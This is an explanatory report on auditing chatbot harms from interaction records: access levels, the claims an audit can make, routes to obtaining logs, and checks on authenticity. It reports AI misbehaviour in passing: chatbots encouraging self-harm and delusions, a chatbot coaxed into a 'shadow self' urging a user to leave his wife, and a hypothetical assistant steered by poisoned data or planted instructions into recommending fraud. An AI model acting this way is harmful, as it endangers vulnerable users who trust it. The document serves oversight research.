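# Auditing AI harm from interaction records, without access to model internals

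## Interaction records, levels of access and the claims an audit can make

An audit of an AI system is a systematic check of what the system does, and sometimes of how its developer built it, against criteria fixed in advance. Auditors have different levels of access. A company's own safety team can inspect the model's internals, while a journalist, a coroner or a worried parent usually starts from a chat log, a downloaded conversation history, screenshots or the step-by-step transcript of a software agent at work. An interaction record is any preserved trace of what passed between an AI system and its users or environment. An audit is records-only when the auditor has only such records and cannot send the system new messages or inspect its internals.

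Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot, a program that plays a friend or partner in conversations that may go on for months. A regulator receives complaints that the chatbot encourages self-harm when users disclose it. The regulator obtains only a random sample of 200,000 conversations from the company's servers. The sample is far too large for its staff to read in full, and it does not show what happened to users after they closed the app. The regulator must work out how much of the allegation it can settle from these records.

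*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies. It includes facilitation of self-harm, the subject of the case, among the risks that an audit should examine.

### Kinds of record and who holds them

One conversation can leave several records, held by different parties. The user can keep what appeared on the screen as screenshots or, if the service allows it, as an exported file of the account's past conversations. The provider, the company that runs the system, has the server log. This is potentially the fullest record, because it can include the time of each message, the version of the model that answered it and the system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before the user's first message, normally hidden from the user).

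An AI agent works through a task in many steps, calling tools, running code or sending messages, and the software around it records these actions and their results in a transcript. The agent's operator usually holds this transcript, and may be a business customer with no connection to the people who trained the model.

Support desks, regulators and courts hold complaints and incident reports, which are less direct records of what happened. Many contain only the complainant's account of what the chatbot wrote, perhaps with a screenshot. All of these records are incomplete, and two copies of the same conversation may differ.

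Brundage and colleagues tabulate what a company might open to auditors, from output probabilities and model weights to board minutes and staff interviews. The table also includes system logs and, under a separate heading for outside feedback, user complaints. Because it starts from what a company can hand over, it omits users' own exports of their interaction records, which may be the best evidence available to an auditor without the company's cooperation.

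### Levels of access

Even black-box access, the lowest level on the usual scale, gives an auditor more than interaction records. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) repeats a definition in which the auditor can send the system queries and observe its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internals, meaning its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). Grey-box access lies in between and, according to Cen and Alur (2024) in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, includes seeing the probabilities that the model assigned to its possible outputs. An auditor can use these to learn how close the chatbot came to writing something else.

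Cen and Alur liken black-box access to being able to crash-test a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect every component as well. By the same comparison, an auditor who has only interaction records can read accident reports but cannot run a crash test.

Each of the higher levels of access includes the ones below it. Anyone with the weights can compute the output probabilities, and anyone who can query the model for probabilities can also see its answers. Interaction records fit this order less neatly, because permission to query a chatbot does not include access to other people's conversations with it. A records-only auditor therefore has evidence that a black-box auditor lacks, despite being unable to query the model.

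Authors use the labels white-box, grey-box and black-box loosely, which causes confusion. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classes logs, system prompts and agent traces as grey-box access and treats an outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) instead assigns regulators grey-box or white-box access, and outside researchers and users black-box access. The regulator with 200,000 server-side conversations fits neither scheme well. It has logs, which suggests grey-box access, but it cannot query the chatbot, as any black-box auditor can. Dehghantanha and Homayoun concede that real access comes in fragments, such as logs without system prompts. It is safer to specify what an auditor can do than to rely on the labels.

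Policy proposals tend to leave out records-only access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels of access to match the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The lowest, which it describes as suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model, is already black-box access.

A regulator can sometimes test a public chatbot directly by opening an account, instead of relying on records. But an account gives access only to the current version, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that providers update their systems without announcing it, which prevents anyone from reproducing earlier results. Once the company has changed the model, the conversations that led to complaints may survive only as records.

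The main weakness of auditing from records alone is that the auditor cannot choose the inputs. If no fifteen-year-old in the sample disclosed self-harm, the auditor cannot learn from the sample how the chatbot treats a fifteen-year-old who does. A black-box auditor, who can query the chatbot, could write that message and send it. That auditor could also send the same disclosure twice, changing only the stated age, and attribute any consistent difference in the replies to the age. Because a chatbot's replies vary by chance, the auditor could also send one message fifty times to see how often the bad reply comes up, whereas a log has only the one reply the user got.

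The records do, however, capture real use. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that researchers and users outside the company often see behaviour that may not emerge under controlled testing, partly because users adapt to the system's outputs. This matters a great deal for a companion chatbot. In an afternoon, a tester can type a disclosure of self-harm but cannot recreate the five months of nightly conversation that came before it, which may determine the reply. Test prompts can show that the chatbot is capable of encouraging self-harm, but they are little help in measuring how often it does. A random sample of ordinary traffic can show how much of that encouragement users actually received.

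Companies can also prepare for tests. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's "dieselgate" as a case of a company engineering its product specifically to pass a test. A company has less opportunity to do this with conversations that took place before anyone announced an audit, although it may still control which of them the auditor gets.

An investigator's access affects how confidently they can explain a harm, as a hypothetical incident devised by Dehghantanha and Homayoun shows. A financial advice firm deploys another company's AI assistant, which steers clients towards a fraudulent product over several weeks and finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. Somebody may have poisoned the model's fine-tuning data, corrupted the documents it consults, or planted hostile instructions in its input. A model update or a weak permission check could also be the cause. The firm can line up its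 logs, prompts and tool calls and replay the parts of the system it controls. The model's developer can test directly whether the data was poisoned. An outside regulator has to infer the cause from the harmful outputs, with much less confidence. All three would agree that the assistant recommended a fraudulent product, but they would disagree about why.

### Five claims

"The chatbot is harmful" can mean several different claims, and the same records may prove one without settling another. The five claims below are ordered by how much evidence they require, starting with the least.

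| Claim | In the invented case | What it needs beyond the claim above it |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: it happened | The chatbot encouraged at least one user who disclosed self-harm to continue. | One authentic record, and a definition of encouragement |
| Frequency: how often | The chatbot did this in a certain share of the conversations in which users disclosed self-harm. | A random sample, and an estimate of how often the coders err |
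| Difference: between groups or versions | The chatbot did this more often with users under 18 than with adults. | A reliable label for each user's group or each reply's model version, and enough cases on both sides |
| Effect: it harmed someone | Some users hurt themselves who would not have done so without the chatbot's replies. | Evidence of what users did afterwards, and of what they would have done otherwise |
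| Reason: why the system did it | The chatbot encouraged users because its training had rewarded agreement with them. | Evidence about how the system came to produce the reply |

The claims are ordered only by the evidence they need, and an audit doesn't have to establish them in sequence. An inquest into one death goes from occurrence to effect without needing a frequency, though it needs much more evidence than the chat log. Establishing the reason takes a different kind of evidence. A regulator could in principle collect medical records and show that the chatbot's replies did harm, and be no nearer to knowing why the chatbot wrote them.

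Even claims in the middle of the table can be wrong in ways that more data will not fix. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether a defendant would offend again. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders at a different rate from others. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another standard, calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same thing for every group. Both analyses used the same data, but the two sides disagreed about what should count as a difference. An auditor of a chatbot has to settle that question before examining the records.

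### Where the idea came from

Auditing in this sense descends from the audit study, a method that social scientists and government economists developed to detect discrimination. The United States housing department used it on landlords in the 1970s. In studies of hiring, researchers send employers pairs of equivalent fictitious applications under names that suggest different races, and count the replies. The method's strength is that the names are assigned at random, so a gap in the replies points to the name as the cause.

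Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, applied the idea to internet platforms and described five designs. Researchers could read the platform's code, collect information about users' normal interactions with it, scrape it with automated queries, impersonate users with programs known as sock puppets, or recruit real people as testers. Sandvig and colleagues thought the last design was the most promising.

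The records-only audit grows out of what Sandvig and colleagues named the noninvasive user audit, which collects users' normal interactions. They did not think highly of it and admitted that calling it an audit might be a stretch. Without manipulation or random assignment, they wrote, a researcher who found that a disadvantaged group received worse search results could not easily say what caused the gap. A representative panel of users would be hard and expensive to recruit. Users also misremember and misreport, with error rates as high as 50% in some survey research, although screenshots, saved pages and browser plug-ins would help. People would not volunteer their most private interactions, so the design could not cover areas such as health.

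Three of these four objections are much weaker when applied to a random sample from a provider's server, but the objection about cause is as strong as it was in 2014. The regulator in the invented case doesn't have to recruit users or rely on their memory. It can also read conversations about self-harm that few users would have volunteered, though whether it should is a separate question.

Server logs came into the discussion some years later, through computer security research. When the Ada Lovelace Institute (2021) listed six audit methods for regulators of online safety, ordinary users' experience was still to be gathered by survey. In the same year, *SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a review of machine-learning governance, called logs a "promising but completely unexplored" method of auditing. The researchers meant the model owner's internal logs, covering the model as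 well as its inputs, and thought that an outside auditor who could not trust the owner might have to rely on queries alone. They also explained why owners might log badly: storage is finite, it is hard to know in advance what will matter, and a log that auditors can read is itself a privacy risk. They were not quite proposing that an outside body work through logs from the company or exports from its users.

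### The case for black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur present the most direct challenge to records-only auditing, arguing that an auditor should have at least black-box access to conduct a meaningful audit. Casper and colleagues had argued earlier the same year that even black-box access is not enough.

Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should be able to query the trained model, after ruling out other kinds of access. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on choices made later in training. The training procedure doesn't determine the model either, though examining it can reveal potential problems. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", and an early look at that formula might have prompted questions before it amplified angry and unreliable posts. The architecture without its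 weights also doesn't determine how the model behaves. Only the trained model can be tied to what the system does when people use it, and querying is the least intrusive way to examine it. Querying exposes no trade secrets, allows the same test to be used on systems that work differently inside, and lets the auditor try situations that have not yet arisen.

They then treat the audit as a hypothesis test. If $f$ is the system and $g(f)$ is the amount by which it exceeds what the rules allow, the system complies when $g(f) \le 0$. For the companion chatbot, $g(f)$ could be the share of self-harm disclosures to which it responds with encouragement, minus the share the regulator will tolerate. The auditor presumes a null hypothesis and rejects it only if the evidence is strong enough. The test's false positive rate is the chance that it flags a system that complies, and its true positive rate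 is the chance that it flags one that doesn't. A common approach is to cap the false positive rate and then look for the test with the highest true positive rate.

The choice of presumption determines who bears the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes compliance, thin evidence favours the company, which then has an incentive to hand over as little as possible. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the company needs to produce enough evidence to clear itself. In either case, evidence can reject the presumption at a chosen significance level but can never confirm it at one. Cen and Alur find that the rules for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, do not specify the presumption. The rules call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant", so an audit of a perfectly fair tool might never satisfy them.

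That same law poses a problem for the view that an auditor must be able to query the system, because its audits use records by default. Its rules require auditors to use historical data, meaning data from the tool's actual use in hiring, and permit test data only when there is not enough historical data. Cen and Alur reply, in effect, that the records are often insufficient (many applicants never state their race, for example, and the rules forbid the auditor to infer it), and that the auditor then needs at least the ability to query the system to construct test data.

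Their argument by elimination does not really apply to interaction records. An authentic log comes from the model that users were talking to, so the objection that many models could have come from the same data does not arise. Their formal account of a black-box audit gives the auditor a set of inputs paired with the system's outputs. A chat log is largely the same, except that someone else chose the inputs and some of what the model received may be missing. They also count watching the ratings that a hiring algorithm gives to applicants as black-box access, which is hard to distinguish from reading the algorithm's records.

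The point about situations that have not yet arisen still holds. However many past conversations the regulator has, they do not let it ask a question that no user asked, or change one word while holding everything else fixed. If Cen and Alur are right that a meaningful audit requires this ability, the regulator cannot conduct one with its 200,000 conversations, or even with 200 million.

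## Obtaining the records

The regulator in the invented case already has its sample. Most auditors must first obtain interaction records, and each way of doing so makes some conversations more likely to be included than others. A mother who knows the passcode to her son's phone can read all of a chatbot's messages to him, but not its messages to other users. A newspaper that sues may obtain 20 million users' conversations after about a year and a half of legal dispute.

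### Donation by users and families

Many chat services let account holders download their history. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, normally within a month. A user can then give the file to a researcher, a journalist or a lawyer without asking the company. The GDPR does not cover the data of people who have died, and it lets each member state set its own rules, so a bereaved parent without the passcode may have no right to the chats.

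A donated file can hold every conversation a person had with the chatbot, including those from earlier months that may explain a later reply, while a regulator's random sample might include only one night of that person's conversations. Auditors can also interview donors and ask for their medical records, which makes donation the best starting point for a claim about how the chatbot affected someone.

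Auditors cannot use donated logs to estimate how common a harm is. Few people donate their logs, and those who do mostly donate because something went wrong. One study of psychological harm drew on the logs of 19 people. If a chatbot had encouraged a delusion in all 19, auditors could not tell from their logs whether it does so with one user in ten or one in a million. Some of the people it harmed most will also be missing, because they have died, deleted the chats, or still think of the chatbot as a friend.

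Donors can consent only for themselves. A woman who asks a chatbot what to do about her husband's drinking has recorded facts about his health that he never agreed to share with a university. Researchers can reduce the intrusion by giving donors a program that strips out names, or extracts only the relevant messages, before the data leaves their computers. The auditor then has to trust the program and trust donors not to remove whatever embarrasses them.

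### Public conversation datasets

The cheapest way to obtain records is to download a public dataset of conversations, which anyone can do. To build the best-known one, *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free use of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In return, visitors agreed to let them record and publish the chats. The dataset contains a million conversations from about 200,000 internet addresses, with the time, model version and rough location for each.

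Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that visitors to a developers' website are not typical users. They also suspect that a chatbot requiring no account attracted people who wanted to write things they would not write under their own names. It is hard to guess whether these biases make conversations about self-harm more or less common in WildChat. Anonymity may encourage disclosure, but few people use a demonstration page for five months and become attached to the chatbot. The page also gave visitors the model without the rest of the ChatGPT product, so even a perfect count of bad replies in WildChat would not give the rate for ChatGPT, let alone for a companion chatbot. WildChat is more useful for testing a team's definitions on public conversations before the team opens a confidential set.

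The conversations expose more personal information than the consent form suggests. Zhao and colleagues ran software to remove personal details from WildChat, but *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found identifying information in 48% of the conversations in which users asked for a translation. Presumably many of those users had pasted in somebody else's letter. The paper also found detailed accounts of sexual preferences and drug use, which software that searches for names and phone numbers does not detect.

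Some chats become public almost by accident. In the summer of 2025, conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by link appeared in Google search results. The users had ticked a box to make them discoverable, though many may not have understood what it did. OpenAI withdrew the feature. An auditor who collects such chats gets real conversations, but the users may not know anyone is reading them.

### Complaints and incident databases

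Complaints can reveal rare, serious events that a random sample would probably miss. If a chatbot produces a certain reply once in a million conversations, a random sample of 200,000 has about an 18% chance of containing at least one instance. A user who received that reply, or a relative who found it, may well complain.

Outsiders can sometimes get complaints from the agencies that hold them. In 2025, WIRED used a public-records request to obtain about 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT from the US Federal Trade Commission. Most concerned ordinary matters such as subscriptions, but a handful alleged that the chatbot had fed delusions or paranoia. The agency may never have seen the conversations behind the complaints.

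Incident databases collect cases that reached the press. *RealHarm*, by Lejeune, Liu and colleagues, gathers the conversations behind publicly reported incidents and labels each by type of harm. The incidents range from trivial to serious. In one, Amazon's customer service assistant asks whether the customer needs anything else, receives a yes, and wishes the customer a nice day. Several others come from an early Microsoft chatbot that told a user it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. In one of these, the user spends many messages coaxing the chatbot to speak as its "shadow self". That conversation proves that the behavior occurred, but it is weak evidence about what happens to people who aren't trying to provoke anything.

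A harm enters an incident database only if someone notices it, keeps a record of it and reports it, and a journalist finds it interesting. Journalists are more likely to be interested if the chatbot belongs to a famous company. After a newspaper reports a suicide linked to a chatbot, users go back to their own logs, and complaints can double even though the chatbot has not changed. Auditors should therefore use complaints to decide which harms to look for, not to estimate how common those harms are.

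### Analysis by the provider

A provider can study all of its conversations without asking anyone for them, but outsiders have to decide whether to believe the result. The most developed public method is Clio, which lets a provider learn what users do without having employees read their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, described it in *Clio*.

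A Claude model first reads each conversation and writes a short summary of something like what the user wanted, leaving out names and other private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings lie close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts them into clusters around a chosen number of central points. Claude reads a selection of summaries from each cluster and gives the cluster a title and a description, again without private details. It also groups the clusters into broader ones, so that an analyst can start with a broad topic such as software development and work down to one kind of bug.

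Clio discards any cluster with fewer than a set number of users or conversations, since the people in a group of three are easy to identify. Finally, a model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that might still identify someone. Tamkin and colleagues tested the process on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they knew in advance, and Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

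This works well for learning that many people ask about web development, but much less well for the companion chatbot case. Suppose that 1,000 of the regulator's 200,000 conversations contain a disclosure of self-harm, and that the chatbot encouraged self-harm in 12 of them. Clio would probably group the 1,000 together by topic. It could separate the 12 only if the summaries recorded what was wrong with the replies, which a summary like "the user discussed difficult feelings and the assistant responded supportively" would not do. Even if the 12 did form a cluster, it might fall below the minimum size and be removed. An analyst could avoid much of this by having the model check every conversation for replies that encouraged self-harm, but only if someone at the company were willing to look for them.

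Outsiders see only titles, descriptions and counts. They cannot reread the conversations using their own definition of encouragement, find out what the size threshold removed, or tell whether the company ran several analyses and published only the most reassuring one. A later study of 1.5 million Claude conversations has the same limitation. Authorised safety staff at Anthropic, however, can trace a suspicious cluster back to the accounts behind it.

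A company could narrow this gap without publishing anything private. It could let an outside auditor write the questions and then read a few hundred randomly chosen conversations in a secure room to count how often the summaries were wrong. Only the users whose conversations were read would lose some privacy.

### Court discovery

Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant material from the other. It can compel a company to produce records it would never volunteer, and it can compel a user to produce their chats. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) points out that chats with an AI system lack the legal confidentiality that protects conversations with a lawyer or therapist. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) cites a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations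 cited in 12 public court cases over two years. In one case, a teenager had sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over the effects of social media on his mental health, and the defence obtained his ChatGPT history, including a question about something his father had said about a settlement. People who sue over a chatbot's replies can expect the other side to read the rest of their chats too.

The largest known transfer of chat logs to outsiders came from a copyright dispute. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles. Other publishers also sued, and the federal court in Manhattan now handles the cases together. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their journalism.

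The records first had to be preserved. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", including chats that users had chosen to delete. *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025) records OpenAI's objections that the few conversations it destroyed could hardly matter when it was already keeping tens of billions, and that the order disregarded its users' privacy. Wang refused to reconsider, and in June Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the litigation, left the order in place. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have been infringing copyright. OpenAI says its duty to keep newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025.

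Stein's inference is stronger for self-harm. Teenagers who have told a chatbot about cutting themselves have good reason to delete the conversation before a parent sees it. A provider that honours the deletion protects their privacy but also removes the kind of conversation the regulator most needs. Because these deletions are not random, the billions of records that remain do not make up for them.

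The dispute over production took longer. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing details that could identify users (de-identification). OpenAI (2025) objected that disclosure on this scale was "irreconcilable" with the rule that discovery must be proportionate, but Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026.

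Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, explains the reasoning. Stein accepted that users had a real interest in privacy but found three protections sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and a protective order restricting what the publishers could do with the data. Users had also given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the police tap. Conversations that reproduced no journalism were still relevant to OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. An auditor of harm needs the unrelated conversations as a denominator. With only the results of a keyword search, the regulator could count bad replies but not calculate what share of conversations contained them, and it would miss every disclosure phrased in words nobody had thought to search for.

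On 15 December 2025, before Stein ruled, OpenAI produced a version of the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the volume "frankly mindboggling" (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*) and told the company to redo the work with fewer redactions. OpenAI delivered a second version on 22 January, a week before fact discovery ended.

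The account of what happened next comes mostly from the publishers. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, they claim that OpenAI deleted or replaced about 10% of the conversations selected for the sample (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They attribute about half of this to deletions that continued despite the preservation order, and argue that the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web. They also say that OpenAI told the court it could not readily search its logs when it had already built tools to do so, and that it had held a separate set of 78 million de-identified conversations since 2023. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI denied violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it installed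 a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). As of 2 November 2026, the court had not ruled on summary judgment, which could settle the copyright claims without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample, but to let them use it to show how ChatGPT works, without treating it as representative. In terms of the five claims, they think a damaged sample can still prove occurrence but can no longer prove frequency. They are right, at least if the damage is as large and as uneven as they allege.

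Few auditors could follow the publishers in seeking logs through discovery. By the publishers' own count, their motion came after at least fourteen earlier motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences. A litigant also needs a legal claim to which the logs are relevant, and the protective order prevents the publishers from passing the conversations to a researcher who wants to study self-harm. But discovery offers more than chats alone, since it also covers internal documents and sworn testimony, which may help explain why a system behaved as it did.

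*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a hostile commentary on the production order, objects that nobody asked or notified the users whose chats OpenAI produced, and doubts that anonymisation can protect them. In 2006, AOL released about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of users' names, and New York Times reporters soon identified user 4417749, a widow in Georgia, from her searches. A long conversation with a chatbot usually reveals more about a person than a list of searches does.

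A cautious redaction tool removes users' ages, but the regulator needs to know whether a user is fifteen or thirty-five. It would do better to ask the provider to replace each user's name with a random code that stays the same across all their conversations, and each date of birth with an age band. What users say about their lives will still identify some of them to people who know them, so the regulator also has to limit who reads the conversations.

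### Regulators' powers and duties to keep logs

A regulator can demand records without suing anyone, but only if it has authority over the system and the provider has kept the records. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use such a system in their work. Under Article 21, a national authority can obtain the provider's logs by making a reasoned request.

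The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring or marking exams, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

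Even then, the duties won't cover most companion chatbots. Companionship is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, although a chatbot that reads emotions from a user's face or voice could qualify as high-risk. The duties also generally don't apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. For systems that do qualify, the Act doesn't state that an "event" includes the words of a conversation, and it lists the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification. A hiring chatbot's provider might argue that times, version numbers and error codes are enough, which would leave an auditor unable to see what the chatbot told anyone.

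Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers obtain internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study the systemic risks these services pose in Europe. A service counts as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the European Commission has designated it as such. A national authority vets the researchers, who must, among other conditions, be affiliated with a research organisation and independent of commercial interests, so a bereaved family or a newspaper cannot use this route. The detailed procedure has been in force since 29 October 2025.

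Whether the data-access rules in the EU's Digital Services Act cover a chatbot depends on what else the service does. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, and a private conversation with a companion chatbot does not obviously fit. A chatbot built into a large social network is more likely to fall under the network's duties. ChatGPT is harder to classify because it also searches the web. In late 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of its search feature, far above the threshold for designation, and in early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. Designation as a search engine might make data about searches available, but not the conversations about loneliness and self-harm. A small companion app would not be covered in either case.

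American law has no general counterpart to Article 40, but the FTC can order companies to answer questions for a study even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test and monitor for harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from engagement, how they develop their characters and what they do with personal information from conversations. It did not send orders to the makers of smaller companion apps, including Replika's. Much of what the FTC asked for is the companies' own account of their measurements, so its staff face the same problem as readers of a Clio report unless they also demand the underlying conversations. The FTC can publish aggregate findings but is unlikely to release the records.

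Some systems fall outside all of these rules. People can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, and run it as a companion on their own computers. No provider then holds a log that an authority could order it to produce. If the chatbot encourages a user to self-harm, the only record of the conversation is on the user's machine, and an auditor will see it only if the user, a relative or the police hand it over.

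### The routes against the five claims

| Route | Occurrence | Frequency | Difference | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | Yes, for the donor's account | No, because donors select themselves | Only over time within one account | Best starting point, since the auditor can interview donors | No |
| Public datasets | Yes, for the model and website that produced them | Only among that website's visitors | Between models or countries, among the same visitors | No | No |
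| Complaints and incident databases | Yes, if a transcript survives | No | No | Leads to follow up | No |
| Analysis by the provider | On the provider's word | On the provider's word | On the provider's word | Only if the provider also follows up users | Only if the provider also examines the model or its training |
| Court discovery | Yes | Yes, if the sample is random and intact | Yes, if group or version labels survive redaction | Only with evidence from outside the logs, such as medical records | Sometimes, from internal documents and testimony |
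| Regulator's order | Yes, if it covers conversations | Yes, if the regulator gets a random sample | Yes, if it also gets ages or model versions | Only with evidence from outside the logs | Sometimes, if it also covers design and training documents |

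## Checking that the records are complete and authentic

A conversation obtained by any of these routes can mislead an auditor even if nobody has tampered with it. A chatbot's reply depends on text and settings the user never sees, so almost every user's copy is incomplete. Forgery is probably rarer than missing information, but an auditor has to check for both.

### What a user's copy leaves out

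| Missing item | Why the regulator in the invented case would want it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | It may instruct the chatbot to praise the user, or to stay in character whatever happens. |
| Stored memory (notes or past chats that the provider adds to new conversations) | A reply that seems to come from nowhere may draw on something the user wrote months earlier. |
| Model version | Without it, nobody can compare versions or tell whether the company has since fixed the problem. |
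| Sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the choice of words | They affect how different the reply might have been on another try. |
| Hidden chain of thought (text the model writes while reasoning before it answers) | It may show that the model had registered the disclosure, though it is not a reliable account of why the model replied as it did. |
| Safety-classifier flags, raised by separate software that scans for dangerous messages | They show whether the company's own systems detected a crisis. |
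| Deleted and regenerated replies | The user may have asked for ten replies and kept the worst. |

Exports from the large chatbots supply some of these items, but their contents differ. ChatGPT's export has stored each conversation as a branching tree, with times and a model name attached to replies, so a regenerated reply sits on its own branch beside the one it replaced. Claude's export has been closer to a plain list of messages with senders and times, and files from 2025 generally did not name the model. Neither export has included the company's system prompt, the sampling settings, or conversations the user deleted. ChatGPT's file has had a field for moderation results, but it is usually empty, and a classifier may have raised a flag even when it is.

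Companies change their export formats without notice, so an auditor should test the current one. It takes ten minutes to open an account, regenerate one reply, edit one message, delete a second conversation and see what the export keeps. The result applies only to exports made around the same time.

A model's name may not identify the software that produced a reply. When users complained that Character.AI's chatbots had changed, a spokesperson told 404 Media that some users might have encountered a test environment that behaved differently. Two people talking to the same character on the same evening may therefore have used different systems. An auditor should ask the provider which experiments each account was in.

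Flags matter mainly as evidence of what the company knew. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a California lawsuit in which a woman alleges that OpenAI flagged her stalker's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated it, but failed to warn the people named in his chats. The stalker's own copy of those chats might not show the flag.

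On companion apps, replies can also depend on hidden character instructions. Each Character.AI reply depends on the chat history and the character's "definition", according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). Someone other than the user may have written that definition. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) distinguishes characters' creators from their users and notes that creators do not control how the underlying model works. Similarly, a 2024 suit by the family of a boy who died alleges that a creator's instructions can guide a character but cannot guarantee what it writes (quoted in Miller and Lennett, 2024, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide*). A cruel definition would help to explain a cruel reply, but it would not absolve the company that let the model follow it.

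### One reply with different histories

Suppose a parent sends the regulator a screenshot of two messages from a conversation with the companion chatbot. The user writes, "I did it again last night. Nobody knows." The chatbot answers, "I'm proud of you. Let's keep it between us." The parent, who knows that the child has self-harmed, reads the reply as praise for cutting and an invitation to hide it.

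The server log might show that the child had been going to a support group in secret, and that "it" referred to the latest meeting. In that case, the chatbot would not have encouraged self-harm, although an adult might still dislike the secrecy.

Or the log might confirm that the child meant cutting, and include a system prompt instructing the chatbot to express pride in whatever the user reports. The regulator would then have proof of what happened but only a lead on why, because the model might have written the same reply without the instruction.

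In another version, the child had asked the chatbot, forty messages earlier, to play a friend in a story about a girl who hides her cutting, so the chatbot was praising a fictional character. Whether that praise counts as encouragement depends on the regulator's definition. The regulator should not assume that fiction makes the reply harmless, because a teenager may find it easier to disclose self-harm through a character than in the first person.

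The screenshot would look identical in every case.

### How a record can be false

Faking a chat takes little skill. Anyone can use a browser's developer tools to change the words on a web page, then screenshot it without editing the image. Other tools generate convincing images of conversations that never happened. An exported conversation is ordinary text, which the user can edit before passing it on.

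Some apps let users edit a chatbot's replies. KIOS's *Lawsuit* (2024) reports that Character.AI labels such replies "edited", and that lawyers for two Texas families said none of the logs in their suit had been edited. The label is useful only if a screenshot includes it. An edit can also affect later replies, because the model presumably generates them from a history that includes the edited text. A reply with no label may therefore build on words the user wrote for the chatbot.

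Selective excerpts are harder to catch, because every word in them is authentic. A user can leave out the prompts that coaxed the chatbot into a bad reply, and a company can quote the helpline referrals but omit what came between them. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company argued from what it called a "full reading of his chat history" that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). That figure could be correct even if the chatbot also coached him, as his parents allege. An auditor would need the whole history to see how the referrals relate to the other replies.

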